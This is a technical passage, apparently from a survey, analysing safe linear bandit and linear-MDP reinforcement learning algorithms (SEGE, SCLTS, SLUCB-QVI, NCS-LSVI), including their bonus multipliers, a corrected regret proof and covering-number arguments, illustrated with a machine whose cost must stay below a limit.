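(1−ρ) × safe action + ρ × random action.

The safe action is initially the baseline, and later it can be any action that is certain enough to earn b0. The weight ρ is small enough that even the worst random action cannot push the reward below b. The algorithm plays the action with the highest estimated reward, without any bonus, if the lower end of that action's confidence interval is at least b and the data in the least explored direction have grown in proportion to √t by round t. Khezeli and Bitar prove an expected regret of order √T log T for ellipsoidal action sets.

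The simulation used a two-dimensional disc of actions, with a baseline reward of 2.24, a best reward of 2.4, a floor of 1.79 and noise with standard deviation 1. SEGE stayed above the floor in all 250 runs. CLUCB, an earlier algorithm that protects only the cumulative reward, fell below it early on. SEGE's regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first because SEGE spent more rounds near the baseline.

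*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) reduces the time spent on the baseline. It sets the floor at a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward (here α is the tolerated loss, not the bonus factor), and its algorithms, SCLTS and SCLUCB, replace the greedy choice with Thompson sampling or a bonus. SEGE explores in about √T rounds because it needs precise estimates in every direction. SCLTS and SCLUCB need to explore only until the estimated safe set is sure to contain the best action, which takes on the order of log T rounds. Their regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and the proof works for general convex action sets that contain the unit ball.

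A smaller tolerated loss allows less exploration, and halving α can multiply the bound on the number of baseline rounds by 16. In one simulation with a baseline reward of 0.5 and α = 0.2, SCLTS's rewards started at about 0.475 and stayed above the floor of 0.4 for all 3,000 rounds shown. Over 100 random problems, its regret varied much less than SEGE's.

These results do not transfer directly to a limit on cost. A floor on reward never excludes the best action, because that action's reward is at least as high as the baseline's and therefore above the floor. The distance between its reward and the floor has the same role as a positive gap Δ in Safe-LUCB, so a short exploration phase is enough. Moradipari and colleagues also consider a floor on a second quantity with its own unknown vector and observations, but they assume that the best action's value on that quantity is at least as high as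 the baseline's. The machine violates this assumption because it vibrates more at its best setting than when idling.

For an upper limit, Moradipari and colleagues state that a modified SCLUCB achieves regret of order √T log T in the Safe-LUCB setting. If so, the T^(2/3) rate is due to how Safe-LUCB explores, not to the difficulty of the problem.

### What changes with more steps

A learner in a linear MDP can use the same estimated safe set at each step, because an action's cost depends only on its own feature. The enlarged bonus is also useful there. The 2021 algorithm by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang relies on both, and on star-convex action sets, as Pacchiano and colleagues point out. But a cautious action can now lose reward in later steps as well as the current one, so the loss that the bonus has to cover can approach H instead of 1.

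The constraint also makes the regression for future reward harder to analyse. As in LSVI-UCB, the regression targets contain value estimates that the learner computed from the same data. With the constraint, these estimates also depend on which actions the learner can certify as safe in each state, and this set changes as new data arrive.

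## Extending the method to many steps

The 2021 algorithm by Amani and colleagues, SLUCB-QVI (safe linear upper confidence bound Q/V iteration), adds the estimated safe set and an enlarged bonus to LSVI-UCB. It assumes star-convex feature sets and a safe action with a known cost in every state.

### The two passes of an episode

In each episode, SLUCB-QVI, like LSVI-UCB, first updates its estimates from step H back to step 1, then takes actions from step 1 to step H.

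At each step h of the backward pass, the learner first works out which actions it can certify. It uses the split of each feature described earlier, in which the cost of the part along the safe action's feature, c∥(s,a), is known and only the cost of the perpendicular part φ⊥ needs a regression. With γ̂ as the estimated vector and Λ⊥ as the data matrix of this regression, the estimated safe set contains every action for which

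c∥(s,a) + ⟨φ⊥, γ̂⟩ + β√(φ⊥ᵀΛ⊥⁻¹φ⊥) ≤ τ.

The left-hand side is the highest cost consistent with the data. For the safe action, φ⊥ is zero and the left-hand side equals the action's known cost, so the set is never empty.

For the cool machine at setting x, the parallel part of the cost is 0.1(1−x). In the first episode, γ̂ is zero and the width is βx. With a noise level of 0.1, λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 shifts of three hours, the radius β needed for the cost estimates is about 2.8. The test is 0.1(1−x) + 2.8x ≤ 0.5, which certifies settings up to about 0.15. In the tight variant, it certifies settings up to 0.02.

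The learner then estimates values as LSVI-UCB does, but the regression target from each past episode j includes only certified actions:

r_h^j + max Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^j, a), over the certified actions a in state s_{h+1}^j.

With the resulting weights w_h, it sets

Q_h(s,a) = min{⟨φ(s,a), w_h⟩ + κβ√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s,a)), H}.

LSVI-UCB uses the same formula with κ = 1. SLUCB-QVI recomputes the targets of old episodes with the current safe sets, so if the certified limit for a hot machine rises from 0.15 to 0.3, the estimated value of every past transition to the hot state can change.

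At each of the H steps in the forward pass, the learner observes the state, takes the certified action with the highest Q_h, and records the reward, the noisy cost and the next state. It does not update its estimates during the pass. If the machine uses a radius of 2.8 throughout, it idles in the first hour of about 15 shifts before trying 15% of full power. The resulting cost readings then begin to raise the certified limit.

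Safety depends only on the cost regression. If the true cost vector lies within the confidence ellipsoid at every step of every episode, all certified actions stay within the limit, however wrong the value estimates are. A poor choice of κ can therefore slow learning, but it cannot make the learner unsafe.

The published theorem uses a single radius β for costs and values, equal to the larger of the cost radius and c·dH√log(dT/δ), where T = KH is the total number of actions and c is an unspecified constant. This makes the safety test stricter than necessary. With c = 1, β would be about 48, and the first certified setting of the cool machine would fall from 15% to less than 1% of full power. The proof requires only that the value radius be at least as large as the cost radius, so the learner can use the cost radius for the safety test. Roknilamouki and colleagues do this in their later version.

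### How large the bonus must be

As in OPLB, the enlarged bonus must keep the estimates optimistic (never below the true optimal value) even when the estimated safe set excludes the best safe action.

Amani and colleagues prove this by backward induction from the end of the episode. After step H no reward remains, so the estimated and true values are both zero. If the estimates are optimistic in every state at step h+1, then with high probability the estimated value of an action at step h, before the bonus is added, is at most one value width, β√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ), below its true optimal value Q*_h.

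If the best safe action a* is in the estimated safe set, a bonus of one width makes up for this error. The learner's maximum is then at least the estimate for a*, which is at least V*_h(s), the optimal value of the state.

If a* is not in the set, let w be the confidence width of its cost. The learner can still go part of the way from the safe action to a*, to the feature

y = αφ(s,a*) + (1−α)φ(s,a0(s)),

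where α is the largest weight that still passes the safety test. By the same argument as for OPLB, α is at least m/(m + 2w). Star-convexity guarantees that y is the feature of an available action. Since Q*_h is linear in the features, the true optimal value of that action is

αV*_h(s) + (1−α)Q*_h(s,a0(s)).

Because rewards are non-negative, Q*_h(s,a0(s)) is at least zero, so dropping the second term leaves a valid lower bound, αV*_h(s). If rewards could be negative, the safe action could have a negative value, and the bound might be too high.

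One unit of the bonus again covers the estimation error. The other κ − 1 units add at least (κ−1)αw, because the value width of y is at least as large as the width of its cost, which is αw. The estimated value of y is therefore at least

α(V*_h(s) + (κ−1)w),

or H if the cap applies. This is at least V*_h(s) whenever

m(V*_h(s) + (κ−1)w) ≥ (m + 2w)V*_h(s).

Subtracting mV*_h(s) from both sides and dividing by w leaves m(κ−1) ≥ 2V*_h(s). The optimal value is at most H, so it is enough to set

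κ = 2H/m + 1.

The width w has cancelled, so the same multiplier works at every stage of learning. This completes the induction for step h. (In one line of the published proof, the expected future value is that of a*, although the argument needs that of y. The slip is harmless, because the induction assumption holds in every possible next state.)

For H = 1, the formula gives the factor that Pacchiano and colleagues use in OPLB. It then grows in proportion to the number of steps:

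| Steps per episode, H | κ for m = 0.4 | κ for m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 41 |
| 3 | 16 | 121 |
| 10 | 51 | 401 |

Such large multipliers can make the value estimates uninformative for a long time, because the formula caps the estimates at H. For the machine with margin 0.4 and a radius of 2.8, the bonus alone keeps every estimate at the cap of 3 for roughly the first 200 shifts. In the tight variant, it keeps them there for all 10,000 shifts. While every state has the same estimated value, the learner cannot account for the fact that running the machine hard now makes it hotter later. The theorem's own radius can only prolong this phase.

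Roknilamouki and colleagues use a smaller bonus for the same purpose. They keep the ordinary exploration bonus at one value width and add 2H/m times the cost width. The added term is zero for the safe action, so it encourages the learner to try only actions whose cost is still uncertain.

### Replacing the episode length with a value difference

The bound V*_h(s) ≤ H can be very loose. Suppose w = 0.2 for the best setting of a cool machine at the start of a shift, with margin 0.4. Then α can be as low as one half, which means running the machine at a third of full power instead of two thirds. This lowers the optimal value by 0.30, from 1.84 to 1.54. The surplus bonus with κ = 16 is 15 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5, five times as much as needed.

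Most of the excess comes from dropping the value of the safe action. The following refinement keeps it. It is a derivation from the inequalities above, not a result in the 2021 paper. Define the value difference

D_h(s) = V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s,a0(s)),

which is the reward lost by taking the safe action once and acting optimally afterwards. The true value of y falls short of V*_h(s) by exactly (1−α)D_h(s). The surplus bonus covers this if

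(κ−1)αw ≥ (1−α)D_h(s).

Because α ≥ m/(m+2w), the ratio (1−α)/α is at most 2w/m. It is therefore enough to set

κ_h(s) = 2D_h(s)/m + 1.

The rest of the induction is unchanged. This version does not require non-negative rewards to bound the loss, but the cap must still be at least as high as every optimal value. With rewards between 0 and 1, D_h(s) cannot exceed the number of remaining steps, H − h + 1. For a three-step episode with margin 0.4, the multiplier can therefore fall from 16 at the first step to 11 at the second and 6 at the third, even without further knowledge.

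For the machine with margin 0.4, the largest value difference is 2/3, which occurs when the machine is cool in the last hour of a shift. This makes the multiplier 4.3 instead of 16. In the tight variant, the largest difference is 0.2, which makes the multiplier 9 instead of 121.

The learner does not know D_h(s) in advance, but the designer may be able to bound it. Idling for an hour loses at most one unit of output in that hour, and it makes the machine more likely to be cool in the next hour, which does not reduce later output. A designer who knows this can use the bound D_h(s) ≤ 1 for shifts of any length, so κ remains 6 for the wide margin and 41 for the tight one.

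The gain disappears if the safe action has lasting consequences. For example, if the only safe action shuts the plant down for the rest of the episode, taking it once could lose nearly all H units of reward. In the one-step case, a safe action with known reward r0 has a value difference of at most 1 − r0, and the formula then gives the factor that Pacchiano and colleagues use in LC-LUCB.

### The regret theorem as published

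Once optimism holds, the rest of the regret proof follows LSVI-UCB, except that each step now contributes up to 1 + κ value widths instead of two. The result is Amani and colleagues' Theorem 1. For δ below 0.5, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most

2H√(T log(dT/δ)) + (1+κ)β√(2dHT log(1 + K/(dλ))).

The first term covers the difference between the states the learner reaches and those it could expect to reach. If the margin varies between states or steps, κ is the largest multiplier.

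Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bound is of order κ√(d³H³T), or κ√(d³H⁴K) in terms of the number of episodes K. The paper describes κ as a constant that characterises the safety constraints, although κ contains a factor of H. Roknilamouki and colleagues later found and corrected an error in the proof. The correction slightly changes the regret bound but does not affect the safety guarantee.

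The regret bound is useful only for long runs. For the machine with margin 0.4 and 10,000 shifts, the bound is at least 117,000 units of output, even with the smallest radius that the theorem allows, while idling throughout would lose only 18,400. The theorem shows how regret grows with K but does not predict the regret of a run of this length.

### Randomising the choice

Amani and colleagues' second algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, handles the randomised version of the constraint, which limits only the average cost of the learner's random choice. The learner applies the same safety test as before, but to the average feature of its distribution over actions instead of the feature of a single action.

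As with OPLB, the learner can always randomise between the best policy and the safe action, so the algorithm does not require star-convexity. The same derivation of κ works because the average of several widths is at least the width of the average feature. RSLUCB-QVI averages the actions' values before capping the result at H, because capping each value first could make the average too low for the proof to hold.

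Randomising can raise the best achievable reward. Suppose the machine can only idle or run at full power. Full power has a cost of 0.7 when the machine is cool and 0.9 when it is hot. Both exceed the limit of 0.5, so a deterministic safe policy must always idle. A randomised policy can run the cool machine at full power with probability two thirds, which brings the average cost to 0.5, although each hour at full power still exceeds the limit by 0.2. The original machine gains nothing from randomising, because each mixture has the same average feature as some intermediate setting.

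The published regret bound for RSLUCB-QVI has the same order as that for SLUCB-QVI, but its second term is twice as large. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The additional terms arise because the action the learner draws may provide less information than the average over the distribution. Regret is now measured against the best randomised policy.

### Finding the best certified action

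In both passes of SLUCB-QVI, the learner maximises its value estimate over the estimated safe set. Amani and colleagues warn that this can be intractable even if the features form a convex set. They describe the objective as linear, but the bonus makes it convex. A convex function can have many local maxima on the boundary of a set, and comparing them all may be impractical in high dimensions.

They avoid the problem by assuming a finite star-convex set, which consists of N line segments from the safe action's feature to N other features. As with LC-LUCB, the learner then only has to compare the safe action and the farthest point certified as safe on each segment.

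Amani and colleagues find these points by line search, but a formula also gives them. Let M be the upper cost estimate at the far end of a segment. The upper estimate rises linearly from τ − m to M along the segment, so the farthest certified point is a fraction m/(M − τ + m) of the way along, or the far end itself if M ≤ τ. For example, if M = 0.9 at full power and the margin m is 0.4, the learner can certify half of full power.

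The computation also grows with the length of the run. As written, SLUCB-QVI computes a safe set for every state in every episode, which is impossible if there are infinitely many states. In practice it needs these sets only for the current state and the states that appear in the regression targets. Unless states recur, 10,000 episodes of three steps still require about 100 million maximisations, most of which recompute old targets. LSVI-UCB's running time also grows quadratically with the number of episodes. Jin and colleagues give it as order d²AKT for A actions. SLUCB-QVI has the extra work of running separate cost regressions for each state.

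RSLUCB-QVI solves an easier problem when the list of actions is finite. It computes a value for each action and then chooses the probability of taking each one, so the objective is linear in these probabilities. The safety test restricts the probabilities to a convex set, so standard convex optimisation methods can solve the problem efficiently.

### Tests on synthetic problems

Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI on random linear MDPs with d = 5, H = 3, K = 10,000 and a threshold of 0.5, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Each feature vector had non-negative entries that summed to 1, and the features of each state formed 100 line segments from the safe action.

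One benchmark was LSVI-UCB given the true cost vector, so it could choose from all safe actions from the start. As expected, it earned more reward per episode than SLUCB-QVI. The difference measures how much reward SLUCB-QVI lost by not knowing the cost vector in these problems.

The other benchmark was LSVI-UCB without knowledge of the costs. It maximised reward minus a penalty of p times the cost. Amani and colleagues tried p = 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. Higher penalties led to fewer violations but less reward. SLUCB-QVI had no violations in the runs, which totalled 600,000 actions.

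The running example shows why a fixed penalty is a weak substitute for a limit. In the last hour of a shift, a cool machine at setting x has a penalised reward of

x − p(0.1 + 0.6x) = (1 − 0.6p)x − 0.1p.

For all four penalties this increases with x, so the best choice is full power, at a cost of 0.7. With a penalty above 1.67, the best choice is idling. No penalty makes the best safe setting, two thirds of full power, the unique best choice. The experiment confirms that SLUCB-QVI enforces a limit where a fixed penalty does not, but it doesn't compare SLUCB-QVI with any other algorithm designed for a per-step limit.

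The experiment also tests the theory only loosely. Amani and colleagues tuned β, so the absence of violations does not confirm that the theoretical radius is the right size. They did not vary the safety margin, so the effect of κ is untested. A plot of reward per episode cannot establish that regret grows like √K.

The problems may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Amani and colleagues drew the reward and cost vectors from a standard normal distribution and do not mention rescaling them. For features of this kind, weights between 0 and 1 would guarantee that rewards and costs lie in the required range, but all five weights of a random vector fall between 0 and 1 in only about 0.5% of draws. Negative rewards are therefore likely, although the derivation of κ assumes there are none. About 42% of the vectors would also be longer than √d, the maximum the safety proof allows.

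### Tests on Frozen Lake

Amani and colleagues tested RSLUCB-QVI on the map of 100 squares described earlier. The map is a version of Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal. Each of the 10 episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps and ended early if the agent reached the goal or a dangerous square. They report the success rate and the return averaged over 20 agents.

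The benchmark was CISR (curriculum induction for safe reinforcement learning), which Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*. In CISR, an automatic teacher supervises a learning agent, the student. The teacher has a set of interventions. Each intervention has its own trigger states and resets the student to a safe state when the student enters one of them. If the trigger states surround all dangerous states, the student cannot reach danger during training. The teacher learns what order to use the interventions in by trying different orders on successive students.

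RSLUCB-QVI and CISR achieved similar success rates and returns. Each of CISR's training units had 10,000 steps, compared with 1,000 in an episode of RSLUCB-QVI, and Amani and colleagues conclude that RSLUCB-QVI learns faster. They used the best-performing version of CISR, which has an optimised order of interventions. Finding that order takes additional training with earlier students.

However, RSLUCB-QVI needs a safe move and its cost for every square, while CISR needs trigger states and a way to reset the student. RSLUCB-QVI also received a reward of 1 for moving to the neighbouring square closest to the goal and 0.01 for any other move, so the agent did not have to learn which way to go from distant successes. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this reward from that of the algorithm.

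The two methods also define safety differently. CISR is designed to keep the student out of dangerous squares during training. RSLUCB-QVI permits any move with an average risk of at most 10%, and these risks accumulate. An agent that makes ten moves with a risk of 5% each has about a 40% chance of entering a dangerous square, even though every move satisfies the constraint. Similar success rates therefore don't imply that the two methods are equally safe.

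The regret theorem has little bearing on a run this short. For a margin of 0.05 and H = 1,000, the formula gives κ = 40,001. As written, the algorithm also fits separate weights for each of the 1,000 steps. By the tenth episode, each regression has at most nine observations for estimating 100 weights. The good results must therefore depend heavily on tuning or on implementation details that the theory does not cover.

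## Checking the regret proof when the allowed actions depend on data

The regret proof for SLUCB-QVI needs a bound on the error of the learner's value estimates. Amani and colleagues took this bound from the analysis of LSVI-UCB, which assumes a fixed set of actions. Roknilamouki and colleagues pointed out that the estimated safe set changes with the data. They proved a version of the bound that allows for this but requires a slightly larger value radius.

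### Why value iteration needs a covering number

The regression targets at step h contain V(s′_j), where V is the estimated value function for step h+1 and s′_j is the state that followed step h in episode j. The estimate is accurate if the deviations of V(s′_j) from its expected value average out. Writing E_j V for that expected value and φ_j for the feature of the learner's action, the proof has to bound the vector

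Σ_j φ_j [V(s′_j) − E_j V],

with its length measured by the matrix Λ_h⁻¹.

If V were fixed in advance, each bracket would have mean zero and a standard concentration inequality would apply. But the state that followed step h in episode j is also the state in which the learner acted at step h+1, so it helped to determine V. In principle, this dependence can keep the estimate wrong however many episodes the learner completes. Suppose the states are continuous, and V equals H at every state the learner has seen and 0 everywhere else. The observed average is then H, while the true expectation is 0.

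The learner cannot produce such a function, because its value functions all have the same form and differ only in a limited number of parameters. The proof therefore fixes a finite list of functions before the run, chosen so that every value function the learner could produce is within ε of one on the list in all states. The covering number N is the length of the shortest such list. If the inequality fails for each listed function with probability at most δ/N, it holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ. In episode k, the squared length of the vector above is then at most

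4H²[(d/2) log((k+λ)/λ) + log(N/δ)] + 8k²ε²/λ.

The last term comes from replacing V by its nearest neighbour on the list. Choosing ε = dH/k keeps this term constant. For the machine with d = 4 and H = 3, ε is 0.0012 after 10,000 shifts. The list must be finite, but it can be very large because only the logarithm of its size matters.

LSVI-UCB takes the maximum of Q_h(s,a) over all actions. If two functions Q differ by at most ε at every state and action, their maxima over the same set also differ by at most ε, because the best action for one is worth at most ε less under the other. A list that covers the action values therefore covers the state values too. Each Q depends on a vector of d weights and a d × d matrix. At most (1 + 2R/r)^n points are needed to cover a ball of radius R in n dimensions to accuracy r, so the logarithm of the list's size, log N, is of order d² up to logarithmic factors.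 Multiplying by H² and taking the square root gives the factor dH in the value radius of Jin and colleagues.

### The error in the 2021 proof

SLUCB-QVI takes the maximum over the estimated safe set instead. Suppose a cool machine is in the last hour of its shift and the learner values setting x at x. The state's value is then 0.3 if the certified limit is 0.3, and 0.6 if the limit is 0.6. The action values are the same in both cases, so a list that covers only the action values can miss one of the two state values.

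The proof of Theorem 2 in Amani and colleagues' paper does not account for this. It defines the state value as a maximum over the estimated safe set, but cites a lemma from Jin and colleagues that applies to a maximum over all actions. The proof therefore lacks a valid covering number and does not establish that the value estimates are accurate to within one value width. Both optimism and the regret bound depend on that accuracy.

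The safety guarantee is unaffected because it depends only on the cost regression. Its targets are observed costs, each with fresh noise, and do not include any function the learner estimated from the same data. The one-step algorithms are also unaffected, since a bandit has no future value to estimate.

### Separating the objective from the constraint

Roknilamouki and colleagues cover the parameters of both the safety test and the action values. They call their argument Objective–Constraint Decomposition. In their notation the safe action has zero cost, so the threshold τ equals the safety margin. The formulas below still use m for the margin.

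For a vector x and a matrix A, let ‖x‖_A = √(xᵀAx), and let x(s,a) = φ(s,a) − φ(s,a0(s)) be the feature difference from the safe action. Every value function the algorithm can produce has the form

V(s) = max over a of ⟨φ(s,a), w⟩ + ‖φ(s,a)‖_A + (2H/m)‖x(s,a)‖_B,

subject to ⟨x(s,a), γ⟩ + ‖x(s,a)‖_B ≤ m,

capped at H. The matrix A contains the data and radius of the value regression, and B those of the cost regression. The first line is the objective, and the second is the safety test for the excess cost.

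Take two such functions, V_1 and V_2, with slightly different parameters. Comparing them directly is awkward because both the objective and the set of allowed actions change. The proof therefore inserts a third function, V_3, with the objective of V_1 and the constraint of V_2. By the triangle inequality,

|V_1 − V_2| ≤ |V_1 − V_3| + |V_3 − V_2|.

V_3 and V_2 allow the same actions, so the argument for a fixed set applies. Their difference is at most the largest difference between the two objectives, which is small if w, A and B are close. (One sentence in the main text of the paper swaps the two pairs, but the appendix has them the right way round.)

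V_1 and V_3 share an objective but allow different actions. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the left-hand side of the safety test can differ between the two. Features have length at most 1, so a feature difference has length at most 2, and

Δ ≤ 2(‖γ_1 − γ_2‖ + √‖B_1 − B_2‖).

Let a_1 be the best action for V_1. It passes the first safety test, so under the second its upper estimate of the excess cost is at most m + Δ. That may be too high. But if the learner goes only a fraction

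α = m/(m + Δ)

of the way from the safe action to a_1, the feature difference shrinks by this factor, and so does the upper estimate. It is then at most α(m + Δ) = m, and the intermediate action passes. Star-convexity guarantees that this action exists. In the paper's notation, the fraction is τ/(τ + Δ).

For example, if Δ = 0.01, the learner can go at least 97.6% of the way when the margin is 0.4, and at least 83% of the way when it is 0.05. The optimism proof uses the same technique to compare the estimated safe set with the true one, while here it compares two possible estimates.

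Going part of the way loses at most a share 1 − α ≤ Δ/m of the value, plus a correction for the value estimate and bonus of the safe action. Exchanging the roles of V_1 and V_3 bounds the difference in the other direction. Together, the two parts give

|V_1 − V_2| ≤ ‖w_1 − w_2‖ + √‖A_1 − A_2‖ + (C/m)(‖γ_1 − γ_2‖ + √‖B_1 − B_2‖),

where C grows at most polynomially with d, H and K. Close parameters therefore yield close value functions, and a finite list of parameters yields a finite list of functions.

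The published proof has two small slips at this point. It bounds the change in the safety test by 2Δ but then uses Δ in place of 2Δ. It also drops the estimated value of the safe action, which can be negative because it is only an estimate. Correcting both slips changes C, but C appears only inside a logarithm, so the result keeps its form.

### Where the extra logarithm comes from

The factor C/m determines how finely the list must cover the parameters of the safety test. For an accuracy of ε in the value function, the cost vector γ needs an accuracy of order εm/C, and the matrix B needs one of order (εm/C)². By the formula for covering a ball, the smaller margin adds about

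d log(1/m) + d² log(1/m²) = (d + 2d²) log(1/m)

to log N. With d = 4, reducing the margin from 0.4 to 0.05 multiplies the bound on the length of the list by about 8³⁶, which raises its logarithm by 75.

Inserting the new covering number into the concentration inequality gives a value radius of

β_v = c·dH√log(dK/(mδ)),

where c is an unspecified constant. The 2021 radius has no m inside the logarithm. The correction is small: with K = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and the same constant c, it increases the radius by 3% for the machine with margin 0.4 and by 9% for the tight variant.

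The correction has little effect whenever the regret bound is useful. This follows from the corrected theorem below, although the paper does not state it. Regret can never exceed KH, and the theorem improves on this only if 1/m is below √K. Then log(1/m) is less than half of log K, so the correction raises the value radius by at most 22%. The constant in the 2021 theorem is also unspecified, and a somewhat larger one would have covered every such case, so the original conclusion about how regret grows was nearly right even though the proof was wrong.

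### The corrected theorem

The corrected algorithm uses the smaller bonus described earlier, with separate radii for values and costs:

β_v‖φ(s,a)‖_(Λ⁻¹) + (2H/m)·β_c‖x(s,a)‖_(Λ_c⁻¹),

where Λ and Λ_c are the data matrices of the two regressions, and β_c is the cost radius given earlier. With λ = 1 and δ below one third, Roknilamouki and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, all actions are safe and the regret is at most

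2H√(KH log(dKH/δ)) + 2(β_v H + 3β_c H²/m)√(2dK log(1 + K/d)).

(The appendix derives the bound with slightly different constants.)

The margin now appears in two places. It is inside the logarithm in β_v, and it divides the term with β_c. Up to other logarithmic factors, the value term is of order √(d³H⁴K log(1/m)) and the cost term of order √(d²H⁴K)/m. The abstract of Roknilamouki and colleagues merges them into the single order

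(1 + 1/m)√(log(1/m) d³H⁴K),

which multiplies 1/m by the new logarithmic factor. The theorem itself does not, so it is slightly stronger than the abstract suggests. The abstract's formula also breaks down for a margin of 1, where log(1/m) is zero. The full expression, log(dK/(mδ)), avoids this.

The theorem covers a modified algorithm that runs one cost regression per step on feature differences, while SLUCB-QVI runs a separate regression for each state. The same repair should work for SLUCB-QVI, because a single matrix and a single vector of past data determine the regressions for all states at a given step. A list covering these two objects would cover all the safety tests. This is an inference, and neither paper contains the argument.

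Roknilamouki and colleagues also simulated a car that must stay in its lane while merging onto an empty road. The simulation had a continuous state space and ran for 1,000 episodes of three steps each. The car never left its lane, and the regret curve flattened over time. These results are consistent with the theorem but provide little evidence about the covering argument, which affects the algorithm only through the size of β_v. The simulation also appears to use a grid of actions with a spacing of 1/8, as in their main experiment, so the action set was only approximately star-convex.

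### What goes wrong without star-convexity

The repair requires an available action between a_1 and the safe action that is close to a_1. Roknilamouki and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of what can happen without one. The states are the positive integers, and the actions are the numbers in [0, 1/3] and [2/3, 1]. Action a has value a in every state. It passes the safety test in state s if γ·s·a ≤ τ, where γ is the estimated cost parameter, so the value of a state is the largest action that passes.

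Let τ = 0.5. In state s, the action 2/3 passes only if γ is at most 0.75/s. When γ rises just above this limit, the learner loses every action in the upper interval at once, and the value drops from 2/3 to 1/3. The drop occurs at γ = 0.75 in state 1, at 0.375 in state 2 and at 0.25 in state 3. These three parameters give the following values:

| Cost parameter γ | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Value of state 3 |
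|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Any two rows differ by at least 1/3 in some state. A listed function accurate to within less than 1/6 can therefore represent at most one row, so the list needs at least three functions. The same holds for any number of states, with γ = 0.75/i for the i-th state. The published proof uses γ = 1/i, which fits a threshold of 2/3. If all actions between 0 and 1 were available, a small increase in γ would lower each value only slightly.

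In this example the factor s·a grows without limit, whereas the theorem assumes features of bounded length. The same argument works with bounded features if we replace s by a number u(s) between 0.75 and 1 that is different for every state. All costs then stay between 0 and 1, and the value of each state drops at its own parameter, 0.75/u(s), so the list again needs at least one function per state.

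The severity of this problem depends on the state space. Only the logarithm of the covering number enters the radius, so one function for each of a million states would add only about 14 to log N. With a continuous state space, however, the example requires infinitely many functions, and the concentration bound becomes useless. The example shows that this method of proof fails there, but not that every safe learner must have high regret. Roknilamouki and colleagues design a different algorithm for action sets with gaps.

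### Whether the randomised version has the same flaw

RSLUCB-QVI, the version that limits only the average cost of a random choice, also takes its maximum over a set that depends on the data, namely the probability distributions over actions that pass the estimated safety test. Amani and colleagues state that Theorem 2 "can be easily shown" to hold for randomised policies. Roknilamouki and colleagues consider only deterministic policies and do not discuss this claim. The claim appears to have the same flaw, since the cited lemma again assumes a fixed set.

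The same repair also appears to work and does not require star-convexity. Suppose a distribution passes one safety test and exceeds the limit of another by at most Δ. The learner can follow it with probability m/(m + Δ) and take the safe action otherwise. This mixture passes the second test and is available for any action set. Its estimated value is the weighted average of the estimated values of the original distribution and the safe action, so it is close to the original value when Δ is small. The remaining steps are the same as before and again add log(1/m) to the logarithm in the value radius. This argument is an inference from the two papers, not a published theorem.

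Suppose a machine can only idle or run at full power, the margin is 0.4, and the upper estimate of the excess cost of full power rises from 0.40 to 0.41. A deterministic learner must then switch to idling, whereas a randomised learner only has to lower the probability of full power from 1 to about 0.976.

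## Handling action sets with gaps

Roknilamouki and colleagues show why star-convexity often fails in practice with the example of a car waiting to merge at an intersection while another car approaches on the main road. The first car can creep forward and let the other pass, or accelerate hard and merge in front of it, but anything in between risks a collision. Driving slowly is the safe action, and the line from its feature to that of hard acceleration passes through actions the car cannot take. Without those actions, a tiny change in the cost estimates can remove every fast action from the estimated safe set, and the covering argument then fails.

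Their algorithm for such problems, NCS-LSVI (non-convex safe least-squares value iteration), begins by taking small random actions. The algorithm replaces the star-convexity assumption with one about the actions close to the safe action and those close to the limit.

### The Local Point Assumption

In a linear MDP, all features lie in one hyperplane, because the transition probabilities of every action add up to 1. For the machine, this hyperplane contains the vectors whose four coordinates sum to 1. The excess cost e(s,a) is the cost of an action minus the cost of the safe action, so its limit is the margin m. The Local Point Assumption consists of a ball condition and a segment condition.

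The ball condition requires a single radius ε, with 0 < ε < m/√d, for all states. In each state s, every point of the hyperplane within distance ε of φ(s,a0(s)) must be the feature of an available action.

The segment condition requires a number ι between 0 and m. Whenever m − ι ≤ e(s,a) ≤ m, the points

νφ(s,a) + (1−ν)φ(s,a0(s)), for (m−ι)/e(s,a) ≤ ν ≤ 1,

must also be features of available actions.

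The learner can vary the safe action slightly in every direction. From any action just within the limit, it can also move towards the safe action until the excess cost has fallen to m − ι. The action set can have gaps of any size elsewhere.

Suppose resonance rules out all settings of the cool machine strictly between 0.2 and 0.4, so that the action set is no longer star-convex. With margin 0.4, the excess cost is 0.6x, which is 0.24 at the upper edge of the gap. All settings from 0.4 to the limit of two thirds are available, so the segment condition holds in this state with ι = 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. If the gap extended to 0.6, ι could be at most 0.04.

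Neither assumption implies the other. The segment condition in the Local Point Assumption is weaker than star convexity, because a star-convex set satisfies it for every ι. The ball condition is stronger, because it requires the actions in each state to vary in all d − 1 directions of the hyperplane. The machine fails the ball condition even without a gap, because its settings in a given state form a single line segment in a three-dimensional hyperplane, with idling at one end.

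The designer needs to know ε and a positive lower bound on ι for the algorithm's guarantee to hold. The value of ι is harder to obtain because it depends on where the gaps lie relative to a limit the learner has not yet located.

### A phase of small random actions

During the first K′ episodes, the learner chooses uniformly at random among the actions whose features are exactly ε away from that of the safe action. All of them are safe. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the assumption that ‖γ_h‖ ≤ √d,

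e(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a) − φ(s,a0(s)), γ_h⟩ ≤ ε‖γ_h‖ ≤ ε√d < m.

This argument doesn't depend on data, so safety in this phase is certain, not just highly probable. With d = 6, the radius must be below 0.163 for a margin of 0.4 and below 0.0204 for a margin of 0.05.

From episode K′ + 1 on, the learner follows the corrected algorithm for star-convex sets, with the same safety test and bonus. If K′ = 0, the two algorithms are identical.

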